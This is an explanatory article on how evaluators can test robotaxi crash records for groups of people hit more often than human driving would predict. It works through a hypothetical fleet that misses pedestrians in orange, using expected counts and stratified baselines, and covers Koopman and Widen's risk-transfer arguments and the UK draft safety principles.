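# Testing automated driving systems for crash patterns that human driving does not explain

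## What the test looks for

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does all the driving of a vehicle under stated conditions, with no human supervising. Several companies run robotaxis on such systems in public traffic. Most judgements of their safety compare how often the vehicles crash with how often human drivers crash over the same distance. In testing for crash patterns, the evaluator also examines whom the vehicles hit, and whether some group of people appears in the crash record more often than human driving would explain.

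Suppose, for example, that a robotaxi fleet hits pedestrians about as often as human drivers do on the same streets at the same hours. About one in six of the people it hits are wearing orange, compared with one in twenty-five of the people it passes. The overall crash rate would not reveal this problem, because it counts crashes regardless of who is hit.

The fleet is hypothetical, and as of October 2026 there is no documented case of a deployed ADS hitting people in one colour of clothing more than others. The known robotaxi failures are mostly tied to particular situations. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, from September 2026, describes failures involving smoke, flooded streets, construction zones and school buses. The closest admission from a developer comes from Musk, who runs Tesla. Potter, in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, reports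 that Musk says the company's Austin robotaxis stop at 11 p.m. because of animals that are hard to see in the dark ("grey kittens on grey tarmac"). Human drivers have trouble seeing those animals too, so a high number of them run over by robotaxis would prove little without a comparison to the number run over by human drivers.

The orange fleet is still worth taking seriously because the software that recognises pedestrians learns from examples, which may be lopsided. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes another hypothetical case, in which the training set has too few people in yellow. The software might then fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. The nearest measured case comes from a test track. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (Insurance Institute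 for Highway Safety [IIHS], 2025) reports signs that some automatic braking systems miss people in clothes meant to make them visible. But automatic braking is driver assistance, so applying this finding to an ADS would take further work.

### Automated driving and driver assistance

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as one that can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The definition appears in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report certain crashes, and it covers Levels 3 to 5 on the industry's six-level scale. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready as long as the vehicle stays within the limited conditions it is designed for, and Level 5 has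 no such limits. A prototype counts as an ADS even with a safety operator in the seat. Level 1 and Level 2 systems can steer, brake or accelerate, but the human remains the driver and has to stay fully engaged.

SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind the levels, does not count automatic emergency braking as driving automation, because it steps in only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. If the braking system misses a pedestrian, a human driver may still brake, but a driverless ADS has no human driver to make up for its miss. Pooling the two kinds of crash would mix failures of a backup with failures of the system doing the driving.

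An automated driving system goes through several steps before it brakes for a pedestrian. First, its sensors take readings. Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, for example, uses cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Detection software finds and classifies objects in those readings. Tracking software follows each object over time, and prediction software estimates where it will go next. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and the vehicle steers or brakes to follow them.

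Each of these steps works with probabilities, which is how a pedestrian's coat could affect whether the vehicle brakes. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes hypothetical software that is 90% confident there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead and assigns a 70% chance to her running into the road. Multiplying the two gives a 63% chance of a person in the vehicle's path. If an orange coat lowered the 90% to 40%, the product would fall to 28%, and a planner set to brake at anything above 50% would not brake. Real planners are more complicated than a single threshold, but a coat could have this effect even if the planning software contained nothing about coats.

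Parts of the system that have nothing to do with colour can also fail. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle, with a human safety driver aboard, killed a pedestrian at night in Tempe, Arizona. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, attribute the technical cause to a combination of defects in the tracking software, an expectation that pedestrians would cross only at official crosswalks, and the disabling of the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. A bare crash count would not have revealed any of these causes.

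### Counting crashes against an expectation

NHTSA defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. The crash rate is the number of crashes divided by exposure, which measures the opportunities for a crash, such as miles driven. If a fleet hit 50 pedestrians in 50 million miles, its pedestrian crash rate was one per million miles.

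Exposure is easy to overlook because the public data omit it. NHTSA warns on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* web page, where it publishes the reported crashes, that companies need not disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. A company with more reported crashes may simply drive more. Even mileage is too coarse for the clothing question, because the evaluator needs to know how many pedestrians the fleet passed and how many of them wore orange.

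The next part of the test is the human baseline, which is the crash rate of human drivers under the same conditions. The conditions must match because they can change the rate greatly. Koopman and Widen point out that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile varies roughly fivefold by road type alone. A fleet that keeps to safe roads would therefore compare well with the state average even if it drove rather badly.

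With a baseline in hand, the evaluator can calculate an expected count. Say human drivers covering the orange fleet's miles would also have hit 50 pedestrians, and that they hit people in orange no more and no less readily than anyone else. People in orange make up 4% of encounters, so the expected count is 2. The fleet hit 8. The observed-to-expected ratio is 8 divided by 2, or 4, where 1 would mean no excess. (If orange helps human drivers notice people, as it presumably does, then the expected count is below 2 and the excess is larger.)

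To judge whether 8 crashes could be due to chance, evaluators calculate a p-value, the probability of a count at least this high if the true expectation were 2 and only chance were at work. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare and independent events, the p-value is about 0.1%. If the fleet had hit 3 people in orange, it would be about 32%, which is little evidence of an excess. Evaluators also calculate a 95% confidence interval for the ratio, using a method that captures the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions. For 8 crashes, the interval runs from about 1.7 to 7.9. For 3 crashes, it runs from 0.3 to 4.4, so a count that small is consistent with no excess but does not rule out a fourfold one.

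The same arithmetic applies to a whole crash record. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) cites an estimate by Smith that an automated vehicle would need to drive 725,000 miles without a crash before anyone could say with 99% confidence that it crashes less often than a human driver. The estimate implies that human drivers crash about once every 157,000 miles. A driver who crashes at that rate would have about a 1% chance of driving 725,000 miles without a crash. For fatal crashes, Smith's estimate was 300 million miles. These estimates date from the early days of the field, but they indicate how much driving such tests require. A test for one group of victims can use only a fraction of the crashes.

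The Poisson model also assumes that one crash does not make another more likely. But vehicles that run the same software can fail together, as Koopman and Widen note. Eight collisions during one bad software update, for example, are closer to one event than to eight independent ones, so a cluster of crashes may be weaker evidence about a group than the p-value implies.

If the 8 crashes still stand out after all this, they show a correlation, in that people wearing orange are hit more often than expected, but not that orange is the reason. Road workers wear orange and stand in the carriageway, so working in the road is a confounder, a third factor that could produce the correlation even if the clothing had no effect. If human drivers also hit road workers often, a baseline that allows for where people stand will account for the excess. A more worrying possibility is that the ADS handles construction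 zones badly in a way human drivers don't, and would hit the workers just as often if they wore grey.

### Outcomes and intentions

People sometimes say that vehicles with a pattern like this "target" a group. In a test for crash patterns, the word can only mean that the fleet hits the group more than expected, which an evaluator can check without making any claim about what anybody wanted. The word is risky because much of the public debate about driverless cars has focused on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which somebody must choose who dies. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) warned that this focus could mislead people into thinking engineers program the cars to go after certain types of person.

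Programmers who are trying to make driving safer can produce unequal outcomes without meaning to, as two cases from Goodall show. In one, taken from a patent, a vehicle in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. It moves slightly towards the small car because a crash with that car would do less harm. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars. In the other case, a vehicle keeps a longer gap behind cars that do a lot of damage in collisions. These tend to be heavy, so the extra crashes fall on smaller and cheaper cars, and perhaps on poorer owners.

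Koopman and Widen distinguish intentional risk transfer from statistical risk transfer. Intentional risk transfer is a design decision about whom to endanger, and they expect it to play a part in only a small fraction of crashes in the near term. Statistical risk transfer happens when total harm falls but harm to some distinguishable group rises. They list groups that might be harmed this way, including road workers, children, people with darker skin and "wearers of distinctive ethnic clothing styles".

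Rules about intent would not cover the orange fleet. In 2017, a German government ethics commission proposed that software should not use personal characteristics to pick a victim when a crash is unavoidable. A fleet that fails to detect orange coats complies with that rule. NHTSA's approach fits this problem better. According to Koopman and Widen, the agency treats a behaviour, design flaw or other issue as a safety defect when it can link the issue to a pattern of harmful events, and it can demand a recall on that basis without showing that anyone meant harm.

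### What an evaluator can conclude

Human drivers produce some of these patterns too. For example, Goodall cites a figure that a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, so a fleet whose fatal crashes skew towards older people may reflect only their frailty. That pattern may be worth an engineer's time, but it doesn't distinguish the ADS from human drivers.

Other patterns are specific to automated driving but have an explanation other than the suspected feature. The best-known example is the rear-end crash. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) reviews earlier work in which crashes under automated driving were more likely to be rear-end collisions, typically after the automated vehicle had stopped. A common explanation is that the vehicle brakes where the human driver behind does not expect it to. If red cars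 rear-ended robotaxis disproportionately often, the first thing to check would be whether red cars followed robotaxis more often. Differences in record-keeping can also create a pattern. For example, NHTSA cautions that a company with good telemetry may report crashes that another company never hears about.

Such explanations rule out the idea that the vehicles single out a kind of person, but they don't make the crashes acceptable. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that is rear-ended twice as often as human drivers but is never legally to blame. Its braking would still need to be fixed.

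The test looks for a residual pattern, which is an excess of crashes in some group that persists after the evaluator has accounted for the factors behind human crashes and for other explanations that can be checked against the data. Such a pattern is not proof, because crash reports may omit a detail that would explain it, such as whether a pedestrian had stepped out from behind a van.

Evaluators first use human driving to predict how many crashes to expect in each group. They then compare the prediction with the crash record and search the crashes it doesn't explain for groups they hadn't thought to name. For any group that stands out, they run paired tests that differ in only one feature, say the colour of a jacket. If the jacket changes the result, engineers trace the failure back through braking, planning, prediction and detection until they find the step that went wrong.

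## How an average crash rate can hide a concentrated failure

A fleet's overall crash rate is an average over everyone its vehicles encounter. Divide pedestrians into groups so that each person belongs to exactly one. If p is a group's share of encounters and r is the rate at which the fleet hits people in that group, the overall rate R is:

R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

A small group has a small p, so its r can climb very high before R moves much.

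In this example, people in orange make up 2% of encounters, and human drivers hit them at the same rate as everyone else. If the ADS hits everyone else at 0.4 times the human rate, those crashes contribute 0.98 × 0.4 = 0.392 to its overall rate, expressed as a multiple of the human rate. That leaves 0.608 before the ADS does worse than human drivers overall. It could therefore hit people in orange at 0.608 ÷ 0.02 = 30.4 times the human rate and still match human drivers on average. Even if its overall rate were half the human rate, it could be hitting people in orange at (0.5 − 0.392) ÷ 0.02 = 5.4 times the human rate.

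The table turns these rates into people, for as much driving as it would take human drivers to hit 1,000 pedestrians.

| Who is driving | People in orange hit | Others hit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| ADS with no special problem (0.4 for everyone) | 8 | 392 | 400 |
| ADS that hits people in orange at 5.4 | 108 | 392 | 500 |
| ADS that hits people in orange at 30.4 | 608 | 392 | 1,000 |

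The fleet that hits 500 people is the troublesome one, because its owner could truthfully advertise that it halves pedestrian crashes. It would hit 400 without the fault, but nobody knows that figure in advance, so 500 doesn't look too high.

Even knowing the figure might not help much, because real crash records are smaller. Over a distance in which human drivers would hit 50 pedestrians, the faulty fleet would hit about 25 and the sound one about 20, but the sound fleet would hit 25 or more by chance about 16% of the time. The count of people in orange is much stronger evidence of the fault. Human drivers would hit one of them over that distance, and the faulty fleet would hit about five. When the expected count is one, the probability of five or more is only about 0.4%.

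The overall rate also depends on which pedestrians the fleet encounters. Suppose the company moves the faulty fleet, with the same software, to a district full of building sites, where 12% of encounters are with people in orange. The overall rate becomes 0.88 × 0.4 + 0.12 × 5.4 = 1.0, so the fleet no longer has an advantage over human drivers. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, warns that expanding the area where a fleet operates can undermine predictions from its past record. A change in the mix of pedestrians is one way this can happen.

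### Why a fleet repeats its mistakes

Human drivers don't all make the same mistakes. If one human driver in a hundred were as bad at noticing orange as the worst fleet in the table, human drivers as a whole would hit people in orange at 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 30.4, or about 1.3 times the usual rate. The average stays low because the other 99 drivers don't share the weakness. In a fleet that runs one version of the software, every vehicle has the same weakness, so the whole fleet hits people in orange at the higher rate.

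Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which one fault produces the same failure in many vehicles because they share software or sensors. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a legal scholar, point out that using the same computer driver in every vehicle also lets a company improve the whole fleet at once.

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, has had a problem of this kind with construction zones. According to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*, Waymo recalled 3,900 cars in June 2026 over a software issue that could lead them into closed motorway construction zones. On 5 November three of its cars drove into one, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's vehicles from the state's motorways. These incidents involve a type of place rather than a type of person, but workers are the people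 most exposed when a car enters a construction zone.

A weakness that has always been in the software tends to produce a steady excess of crashes. Each crash still depends on a separate chance encounter between a vehicle and a person in orange, so the crashes are scattered over the months and the Poisson calculation remains fairly accurate. Other common causes produce clusters of crashes. Koopman and Widen's examples include a power cut that disables traffic signals, an overloaded mobile network and a botched software update. Any of these could affect hundreds of cars at once, in ways that human drivers are unlikely to experience.

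Bunching of crashes affects forecasts of deaths most, because deaths are rare. Koopman and Widen put the US rate at about one death per 74 million miles. If crashes were independent, a fleet with that rate would have about a 5% chance of driving 220 million miles without a death, so an evaluator who assumes independence would take such a record as good evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers.

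Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a week and receives new software every week. Its ordinary driving kills nobody, but each update has a 1% chance of containing a fault that kills 20 people before engineers withdraw it. That averages 0.2 deaths a week, or one per 50 million miles, which is worse than the human rate. Yet the chance that 22 updates in a row are all sound is 0.99²², so the fleet has about an 80% chance of driving 220 million miles without a death. If deaths occurred independently at the same average rate, that chance would be about 1%. The numbers are invented and the faulty update is unusually deadly, but even with milder faults, an evaluator who counted miles would overestimate the evidence, because 220 million miles test only 22 updates.

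Koopman (2025) makes a related complaint about mileage in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. He writes that every software update, and every change in the environment where the vehicles operate, could invalidate the experience gathered before it.

Because deaths are rare, companies can try to predict them from minor crashes, which are much more common. Koopman and Widen think it is not yet clear how accurate such predictions will be. A bad update could cause a cluster of severe crashes that nobody would have predicted from earlier minor ones.

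### Risk transfer and risk hot spots

In 2017, the German ethics commission proposed that regulators license automated driving only if it is expected to do less harm than human driving. The industry calls this a positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen accept this condition as necessary but argue that it is not sufficient. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated driving halves total deaths, but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because an automated vehicle rolled through a stop sign.

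They admit that outcomes this specific are unlikely, but use the cases to show that anyone who hesitates over them must care about something besides the total. The school-bus case is about who gets hurt, while the stop-sign case is about how they get hurt, since every pedestrian in it might be safer than before.

Statistical risk transfer is about who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen think the public is unlikely to accept it, especially if the group that loses out is vulnerable. Their list of vulnerable groups includes cyclists, older people, people with sensory impairments or restricted mobility, and wearers of distinctive ethnic clothing. The last group is the closest match to the orange fleet case.

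Koopman has since adopted a broader term, "risk hot spots", for patterns of incidents that share an identified characteristic. He was using it by the mailing-list message of 17 December 2025, and he explains it at length in the essay on "safe enough". The essay is undated, but he probably wrote it in the first half of 2026. It mentions public concerns that "persist into 2026", and it belongs to a series whose first season had finished by the summer, judging by Koopman and Yoshida in *Weekly News*.

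Koopman's thought experiment there is harsher than the school bus example. All cars become automated overnight, and annual US road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. Every one of the 10,000 is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding vehicle that has just run a red light. Koopman guesses that the public would hear about the children rather than the 30,000 lives saved, and would be right to object. He also notes that the industry already thinks in terms of hot spots when doing so helps its case. Companies like to say that computers don't drive drunk or distracted, and drunk and distracted driving are hot spots for human drivers.

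A hot spot need not involve a risk transfer, or even an injury. Koopman counts robotaxis that drive into floodwater or block a fire station's driveway as hot spots. Clothing could also produce a hot spot without a risk transfer. Suppose an ADS hits people in orange at 0.9 times the human rate and everyone else at 0.1 times. People in orange are slightly safer than they were with human drivers, so no risk has shifted onto them and their observed-to-expected ratio is below 1. But they are nine times as likely to be hit as anyone else. That would be a strong hint that the software has trouble with orange, and an evaluator who compares the fleet only with human drivers would miss it.

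### Should the total decide?

Koopman and Widen argue mainly against *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Kalra and Groves. According to Koopman and Widen, the report popularised the idea that being 10% better than human drivers is enough to justify deployment, because waiting for nearly perfect systems leads to avoidable deaths.

This argument is stronger than the school-bus case makes it look. Suppose again that a fleet hits 500 pedestrians where human drivers would hit 1,000. Keeping it off the road would spare 88 people in orange, but 588 other people would be hit. Those 588 are as real as the 88, although nobody could ever name them, because with the fleet on the road their crashes don't happen. Human driving isn't inherently fairer, because it also exposes some people to much more danger than others. A pedestrian who didn't know what she would be wearing when she next crossed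 a road ought to choose the fleet, since it halves her risk.

Koopman and Widen describe, without endorsing, a long-run version of this argument, in which a temporary rise in deaths could be justified if it brought safe automated driving sooner. The case for the orange fleet doesn't depend on accepting such a rise, because the fleet's total is already lower.

The argument that people don't know beforehand whether they will be at higher risk is weakest for people who do know. Someone who happens to own an orange jacket can leave it at home, but road workers have to wear theirs, and some people's faith or culture prescribes how they dress. Both groups can see beforehand that the fleet multiplies their own risk by more than five so that other people's can fall. Koopman gives a similar example in which affluent robotaxi riders face no risk of death while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples.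 By his figures, pedestrian deaths would rise from about 7,500 a year to about 22,500, just over half of today's 40,000 road deaths. Total road deaths would still fall a great deal, but he asks how the pedestrians would feel about that.

Counting lives doesn't settle the matter in the fleet's favour, because the choice is rarely between this fleet and none. If engineers repair the fault, the fleet hits 400 people instead of 500, so even someone who cares only about the total should want the repair. The disagreement is about what to do until the repair is ready. On the total alone, the fleet should keep driving, since human drivers would do worse in the meantime. Someone who gives weight to risk transfer would take it off the road, or at least keep it away from places where many people wear orange. Keeping it away from those places looks like the better answer if the company knows where they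 are, because doing so removes much of the extra danger and keeps most of the benefit.

Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes an author of the book *Driving Intelligence* who doubts that statistical arguments are good enough and says that a drug trial with as many deaths would surely have been halted. But a trial's monitors compare deaths with those in a control group, which serves the same purpose as a human-driver baseline. Doctors can also withhold a drug from the patients it harms and keep giving it to the rest.

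Koopman and Widen also appeal to the law, which judges a driver on the particular crash. Someone who saves 1,000 lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". That is a good reason to hold companies liable for negligent driving, and a court can award damages to a victim without banning the fleet. But it doesn't show that fewer people would be hurt if the fleet were kept off the road.

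Much of the rest of Koopman and Widen's case is a prediction about public opinion. If people turn against automated driving after a series of deaths with an obvious pattern, the lives it would have saved are lost too. So even someone who cares only about the total number of deaths has a reason to care about patterns. But the evidence for the prediction is thin. Koopman and Widen cite Liu and colleagues, who found that people might tolerate automated vehicles that are four or five times as safe as human drivers, while a broadly acceptable standard would be a hundred times as safe. That suggests the public wants far more than a 10% improvement, but it is little evidence of how people would react to a large improvement that is unevenly shared.

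Finally, automated driving may not reduce total deaths. Zipper (2026) argues in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that no one has shown that it does, and that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes even if the technology proves less dangerous. Yoshida and Koopman say in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* that robotaxis need to drive hundreds of millions more miles before we can tell whether they save lives. Companies have more data on injuries than on deaths, and Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have.

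A net improvement can also come from something other than the automated driving. Koopman and Widen imagine vehicles that have 10% fewer deaths than the rest of the traffic only because they have automatic emergency braking, which older cars lack. In their example, the vehicles are more dangerous with the computer driver on than with a person driving. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy", because the benefit of the braking offsets the harm the computer driver adds. They expect it mainly where a human has to supervise the automation, but an ADS should also be compared with human drivers in similarly equipped cars.

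Koopman proposes requiring a fleet to meet several minimum requirements instead of judging it by one number. In a weighted total, gains for one group can offset losses for another, even with carefully chosen weights. His requirements include a positive risk balance and "no substantive increase of risk to an identifiable road user demographic". A fleet could meet them all without being perfect. He acknowledges that this approach might save somewhat fewer lives at first than aiming for the lowest total.

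A rise from 1.0 to 5.4 surely counts as substantive, so the proposal would stop the orange fleet if people in orange count as a demographic. But Koopman doesn't say how small an increase must be to be tolerable, or how finely an evaluator may divide the public into groups, and most of the hard cases would depend on those choices.

### What official bodies ask for

Official bodies have mostly agreed with Koopman and Widen on the principle. According to Koopman and Widen, the European Commission's 2020 expert report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, recommends that no category of road user should face an increased risk of harm, even if total harm falls. The report also suggests that automated vehicles should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities of risk. This second recommendation could apply to the ADS that hits people in orange at 0.9 and everyone else at 0.1,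 even though it hasn't raised anyone's risk.

Whether the orange fleet meets the first recommendation depends on how "category" is defined. If the categories are pedestrians, cyclists and car occupants, the fleet passes, because it hits half as many pedestrians as human drivers do. It fails only if people in orange count as a separate category.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission published a joint report on automated vehicles in 2022. Koopman and Widen say it recommends not shifting risk onto vulnerable groups. The commissions also considered three possible safety standards, which the Department for Transport lists in *Automated vehicles* (2026), its consultation on new safety principles. The standards would require an automated vehicle to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who is never at fault in a crash, or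 safer overall than the average human driver.

The fleet that has half the human crash rate but keeps failing to notice people in bright clothing would meet the standard based on the average driver. It would have trouble meeting the other two, because a careful driver wouldn't keep making that mistake. Everyone who responded to the commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The commissions left the choice of standard to ministers and recommended a law requiring them to publish it.

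That law is the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires a statement of safety principles. Ministers will use the statement when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle and when reviewing the self-driving fleet's performance each year. The department published its draft on 17 June 2026. It chose the standard of careful and competent human drivers and proposed ten principles. Under the sixth, self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all, which includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

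This wording is weaker than the European recommendation. It rules out a disproportionate increase but seems to allow a proportionate one, and the draft doesn't specify what an increase should be in proportion to. The wording is also weaker than the department's own explanation that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group. The principle applies to "any" group, but the department's examples when it first proposed a fairness principle were cyclists and pedestrians, so a company could argue that pedestrians wearing certain clothes are too narrow a group to count.

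Some of the people with the most at stake in these definitions have not been heard. The Department for Transport's summary of an earlier call for evidence, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), lists 80 responses, including 11 from safety and road user groups but none from disability groups. Some respondents worried that the plans took too little account of the risks to motorcyclists and other vulnerable road users.

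The draft sets no numerical target, so there is no maximum ratio for any group. The department explains that British fleets will be too small for some years to yield statistically significant results, and that crash figures arrive too late to help with authorisation. If there are too few data to test a fleet's overall crash rate, there are even fewer to test the rate for people wearing orange. Officials would have to apply the sixth principle mostly by observing how a vehicle behaves in simulation, on a track and in road trials. Those tests can detect a failure linked to clothing, but only if they include different kinds of clothing.

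The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). According to Clinch and Chamberlayne's *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, officials particularly wanted views on the sixth principle and on the seventh, which concerns safe interaction with the people most at risk. Their law firm, Stewarts, asked for a duty to take active steps to minimise risk, where the draft only has vehicles "seeking to" minimise it. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026), the technology industry's trade body, techUK, supports the decision to use behaviours instead of numerical targets and asks officials to apply the principles flexibly. As of autumn 2026 the statement is still a draft, and Parliament must approve the final version before it takes effect.

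## Working out which crashes human driving would lead us to expect

A human baseline has to come from driving under the same conditions as the fleet's, and the national crash rate rarely does. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) notes that national figures are often not comparable because the driving environment, the age of the vehicles and the definition of a crash all differ. Koopman and Widen describe an unfair comparison between a new automated vehicle with high-end safety features, driving on empty city streets in fair weather, and the average human driver, who drives a 12-year-old car with outdated features on dangerous secondary roads, sometimes in snow or at twilight, and is sometimes drunk.

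The definition of a crash can matter as much as the weather. *Randomized trials and self-reported accidents as a method to study safety-enhancing measures* (Lahrmann, Madsen and Olesen, 2018) reports that official Danish statistics listed 830 injured cyclists in 2014, but that counting hospital patients brings the number to 16,481. Many of them had fallen off their bicycles, but 4,611 had crashed with somebody else involved, and the official statistics included fewer than one in five even of those. A robotaxi company that reports every contact would look much worse than human drivers if compared with such a record. For a fair comparison, the evaluator should count only the fleet crashes that would have been reported to the police if a human had been driving.

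### The factors behind human crashes

The table lists the main things that make human crashes more or less likely, with the usual ways of measuring them.

| Factor | How evaluators measure it | Does it apply to an ADS? |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Breath and blood tests, roadside surveys | No |
| Distraction | Drivers' admissions, phone records, in-car cameras | No |
| Fatigue | Hours awake, time of day (no equivalent of a breath test exists) | No |
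| Driver age | Licence records | No |
| Speed | Onboard crash recorders, speed surveys | Yes, but the ADS chooses its own speed |
| Light | Time of day, notes on street lighting | Yes for cameras; lidar supplies its own light |
| Weather | Police reports, weather stations | Yes, unless the fleet stops running in bad weather |
| Road type | Maps, posted speed limits | Yes, within the fleet's operating area |
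| Vehicle equipment | Model year and specification | Yes |
| Where pedestrians are | Street counts, video | Yes |

Crash records can show how many of the drivers who crashed had been drinking, but not how many drunk drivers got home safely. One solution is a case-control study, which compares people who crashed with people who used the same roads and didn't. For *Motorcycle rider conspicuity and crash related injury* (2004), Wells, Mullin and colleagues interviewed 463 motorcyclists, or proxies for those who had died, after crashes in Auckland, New Zealand, that killed or injured someone. They also interviewed 1,233 riders they had found at 150 randomly chosen roadside sites.

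About 20% of the riders who crashed had drunk alcohol in the previous 12 hours, compared with about 10% of the others. The odds of having drunk were about 2.1 times as high among riders who crashed as among those who didn't, and when crashes are rare, this odds ratio is close to the relative risk. The same raw comparison gives odds ratios of about 2.2 for night versus daylight, 2.0 for rain versus fine weather, and 2.2 for riders aged 15 to 19 versus those 25 and over. These figures show that ordinary conditions can double a crash rate, although the effects overlap, since young riders may also be the ones out at night, and their sizes won't carry over to cars hitting pedestrians.

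Drunk drivers raise the human crash rate that an evaluator compares the fleet with. Koopman and Widen treat it as a policy decision whether to use an average baseline, which includes these drivers, or an unimpaired baseline, which doesn't. The choice affects the expected pattern of crashes as well as the overall rate. Suppose drunk drivers cause 30% of the crashes in which human drivers hit pedestrians at night and 5% of those by day, and account for a negligible share of miles driven. Against an unimpaired baseline, a fleet that exactly matched the average driver would have an observed-to-expected ratio of 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43, at night, but only 1.05 by day. An evaluator might conclude that the software has trouble detecting pedestrians in dark clothing, even though the difference comes entirely from leaving drunk drivers out of the baseline.

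An unimpaired baseline is right for testing whether the ADS drives as well as a sober person. The average driver is a more cautious baseline for finding patterns that human driving doesn't explain, because human driving includes drunk driving. An evaluator who uses both will at least see which patterns depend on the choice of baseline.

The evaluator should adjust for the speed limit, which is a condition of the road, but not for the ADS's own speed, because that is part of how it drives. If the ADS fails to slow down for people wearing orange, comparing it with human drivers who were going equally fast would hide the fault.

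The human-driving baseline should come from cars with similar equipment, so that the benefits of safer equipment aren't mistaken for good automated driving. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall of a driver-assistance feature whose early adopters had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off, after adjustment. The same cars still seemed much safer than the average US vehicle.

### Building an expected count

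The evaluator first divides the fleet's exposure into strata, which are sets of encounters under similar conditions, such as daylight encounters on dry residential streets. In each stratum, the evaluator multiplies the number of encounters with the group in question by the human crash rate. The sum of these products is the expected count E:

E = n₁λ₁ + n₂λ₂ + … + nₖλₖ

Here n is the number of times the fleet encounters someone from the group in a stratum, and λ is the rate at which human drivers hit people in that stratum. If the fleet hits O people from the group, the observed-to-expected ratio is O ÷ E.

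For example, suppose a fleet has a million encounters with pedestrians. Of these, 980,000 are outside work zones, where 1% of encounters are with people in orange and human drivers hit 1 person per 10,000 encounters. The other 20,000 are inside work zones, where 80% of encounters are with people in orange and human drivers hit 5 people per 10,000. In both places, human drivers hit people in orange at the same rate as everyone else.

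| Place | Clothing | Encounters | Human crashes per 10,000 | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside work zones | Orange | 9,800 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Outside work zones | Other | 970,200 | 1 | 97.02 |
| Inside work zones | Orange | 16,000 | 5 | 8 |
| Inside work zones | Other | 4,000 | 5 | 2 |

Human drivers would hit about 9 people in orange in 25,800 encounters, and about 99 other people in 974,200 encounters. That makes people in orange 3.4 times as likely to be hit per encounter, although their clothes have no effect on the risk inside or outside work zones. The difference comes entirely from where they stand, since 62% of the encounters with people in orange are in work zones, compared with 0.4% of the encounters with everyone else.

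If the fleet hits 9 people in orange, the ratio is 1 and the test finds no excess. If it hits 27, the ratio is 3, which chance alone would almost never produce. An evaluator who ignored work zones would apply the overall rate of 1.08 per 10,000 to all 25,800 encounters and get an expected count of 2.8. The 9 crashes would then look like about three times as many as expected.

Road workers do stand out in this way. Williams, Kassing and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Worker Perceptions of Wearable Lighted Apparel*, report that the US standard for road workers' clothing allows fluorescent yellow-green, orange-red and red. They also cite a count showing that vehicles killed 40 highway workers who were on foot in 2023, nearly 60% of highway worker deaths that year.

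Real evaluators rarely have encounter counts as tidy as these. Human crash rates are usually given per mile, and nobody counts the pedestrians that human drivers pass. Miller, Kendrick and colleagues had to build a similar rate for cycling routes in Nottingham in *Use of conspicuity aids by cyclists and risk of crashes*. A researcher counted cyclists for two-hour periods at random points on each route, and the team combined those counts with the route's length and the crashes in police records.

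A fleet's own cameras could supply its encounter counts, but its detection software could miss some encounters. Software that misses 40% of people in orange would log 15,480 encounters with them instead of 25,800. The expected crash count would fall to 5.4, and 9 crashes would look like an excess. The software would have a fault, but the crash record wouldn't be evidence of it. It would be better to have people label a sample of the raw video.

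When a company doesn't disclose its mileage, researchers can use quasi-induced exposure instead, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for rear-end crashes. This method treats drivers who did nothing to cause a crash as a rough sample of everyone on the road. When mileage is available, researchers should match it to the crashes, accounting for geography, road type and operating conditions, according to the RAVE checklist for such studies as described in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026).

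### The regression version

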